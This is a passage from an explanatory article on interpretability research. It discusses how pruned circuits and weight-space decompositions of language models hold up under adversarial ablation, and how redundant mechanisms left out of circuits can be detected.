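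Bushnaq and colleagues explain that the small circuit can produce "her" but cannot suppress other pathways in the model that lead to different words. When the rest of the model is off, those pathways do not compete with the circuit. Many of the 150 subcomponents may be there to suppress them.

The small circuit's six members correspond almost exactly to the strongest parts of the two main pathways in the larger one. One pathway carries the gender of "princess" forward, and the other responds to the verb. Removing a single subcomponent of the gender pathway from the full model changes the model's top prediction to "his". The small circuit therefore leaves out a great deal, but unlike some of Drori's nodes, its members seem to play the same role in the original model as in the circuit.

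The ratio of 150 to 6 also overstates the effect of the adversary. The search without it used a penalty on importance about 11 times as strong, which would by itself favour a smaller circuit. In a second example, where the model has to close an angle bracket, the penalty was only twice as strong, and the search found 14 subcomponents without the adversary and 158 with it.

The bracket example also shows how a pruned run can mislead researchers about which parts of a circuit matter. At the position before the closing bracket, removing the circuit's second-layer attention outputs from the full model lowered the probability of the correct bracket from 0.547 to 0.015. Removing them from the larger circuit lowered it to 0.021 when the adversary was active. When everything outside that circuit was switched off instead, removing them left the probability at about 1, so a researcher using only this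 test would conclude that these outputs do nothing.

### How robust the decomposition is

The same tests apply to the decomposition as a whole. If the subcomponents with zero importance were unnecessary, the model's loss would be the same at any strength of those subcomponents. For each strength, the table gives the loss on ordinary text and the share of pretraining compute at which the original model reached that loss.

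| Strength of the subcomponents | Loss | Equivalent share of pretraining compute |
|---|---|---|
| Original model, not decomposed | 2.71 | 100% |
| All at full strength | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random, between importance and 1 | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Full if importance is above 0, otherwise off | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Full if importance is above 0.1, otherwise off | 2.95 | 11.3% |
| Equal to importance | 2.99 | 9.4% |
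| Full if importance is above 0.5, otherwise off | 3.02 | 8.0% |

Switching off every subcomponent with zero importance raises the loss by 0.23, compared with 0.13 for random strengths, which leave those subcomponents half on average strength. So the supposedly unused subcomponents still contribute something. Bushnaq and colleagues write that they could get almost perfect scores for the settings in which strength equals importance, or depends on whether importance is above 0, by adding those settings to the training objective, but that such scores would not mean the decomposition had captured more of the model. A pruning search optimizes for much the same kind of score.

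Adversarial ablation does far more damage. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's output probabilities and the ablated model's, which is 0 when the two are identical. After 20 steps of adversarial optimization it was 0.83, and the generated text was not entirely nonsensical. It rose to 1.35 after 40 steps, 3.84 after 80, 25.3 after 160 and 40.2 after 320. A model that assigned equal probability to all 50,277 tokens would have a divergence of at most ln(50,277), or 10.8. By 160 steps, the adversary has therefore made the model much worse than uniform guessing by changing only parts to which the decomposition assigns less than full importance.

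### Why complete robustness is not the goal

Bushnaq and colleagues expect they can make the decomposition substantially more robust, but they do not want it to withstand every ablation. A network can store more mechanisms than it has neurons, and the mechanisms then interfere slightly with one another. Most mechanisms are not in use on any given input and add only a little noise.

The 200 small contributions of 0.1 could instead be noise of this kind, with signs that vary at random from prompt to prompt. They would then largely cancel, so it seems reasonable to leave them out of an explanation. But if the adversary can see the signs on a particular prompt, it can keep only the positive contributions and shift the output by about 10, as it did with the systematic cancellation. To withstand this, a circuit would have to include every mechanism that adds any noise.

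Applying the same ablation to many prompts distinguishes the two cases. Removing the same 100 components does damage every time if the cancellation is systematic, but has little effect on the next prompt if the cancellation is noise, because the signs change. Bushnaq and colleagues therefore make the adversary use the same values of r for all texts in a batch. The commenter under Drori's post recommends a similar restriction for circuit searches.

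Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no fully satisfying answer to how many steps a decomposition should survive, and suggest thinking about practical uses. For example, someone who wants to erase a model's knowledge of biology will remove subcomponents that matter in texts about biology, and needs the model to behave normally on everything else. That person has little reason to care whether a finely tuned combination of ablations that nobody would choose could break the model. Bushnaq and colleagues also acknowledge that the supposedly unused mechanisms are "somewhat" involved in the computation, so an explanation that omits them is only mostly faithful.

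Robustness also lets researchers combine explanations. Suppose one set of subcomponents explains the model on one prompt and another set explains it on a second. If each set works under any ablation of the rest, the two sets together should work on both prompts, because adding one set to the other only leaves some of the rest switched on. A circuit that depends on the absence of certain components may fail when combined with a circuit that contains them.

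### Redundant mechanisms that the search leaves out

A circuit can survive an adversary and still be incomplete. In Wang and colleagues' example of two parallel sub-circuits, suppose each gives the right answer a lead of 10 logits. The probability of the right answer is above 0.9999 with either sub-circuit alone, and barely higher with both. A search that penalizes circuit size will keep one and drop the other. The adversary can then run the dropped sub-circuit at any strength without noticeably changing the output, so the circuit passes even though it is missing one of the two sub-circuits the model uses.

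Vigouroux and Sharkey (2026), in *Targeted Recovery of Weight-Space Mechanisms From Neural Networks*, looked for such omissions. Their method decomposes only the mechanisms that a model uses on chosen inputs and puts the rest of the weights into a catch-all component. Anything redundant may end up in that component and go unstudied.

Their test compares the effect of removing a subcomponent from the full model with the effect of removing it from a circuit that runs by itself. If the catch-all contains a duplicate, the removal should do little harm in the full model, where the duplicate can take over, and more harm in the circuit. They flagged a subcomponent if removing it raised the divergence by less than 0.1 in the full model but by more than 0.2 in the circuit.

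To check that the test can detect omissions, they trained a small model with two attention layers to copy a number from one position to the next. During training, they randomly switched off one layer or the other, so each learned to do the copying alone. The decomposition missed many of the duplicated attention subcomponents, and the test flagged them.

They then applied the test to two language models. In the four-layer model that Bushnaq and colleagues had decomposed, they extracted the subcomponents used for CSS, the code that sets the appearance of web pages. Some of these seemed to have duplicates in the catch-all. In a 12-layer model, they extracted the subcomponents that complete the Python code "import numpy as" and "import pandas as" with the standard abbreviations "np" and "pd". They found no sign of missing duplicates there.

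Vigouroux and Sharkey call these results preliminary because the test works for only a small fraction of subcomponents. For the test to work, the duplicate must compensate almost completely in the full model. If it compensates only partly, the removal disturbs the model too much for the two effects to be comparable.

An editing experiment supports the result for the two abbreviations. When Vigouroux and Sharkey removed the subcomponents specific to these completions from the full 12-layer model, the model could no longer produce the completions, but its output on other text hardly changed. The catch-all was still active, so if it had contained a complete duplicate of what they removed, the model should still have produced them.

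Gao and colleagues ablated their pruned circuits from the full model, and performance collapsed. This makes it unlikely that the circuits omit a complete second mechanism for the task. It does not rule out duplicates of single steps, because a spare copy of one step cannot do the task once the other steps are ablated.
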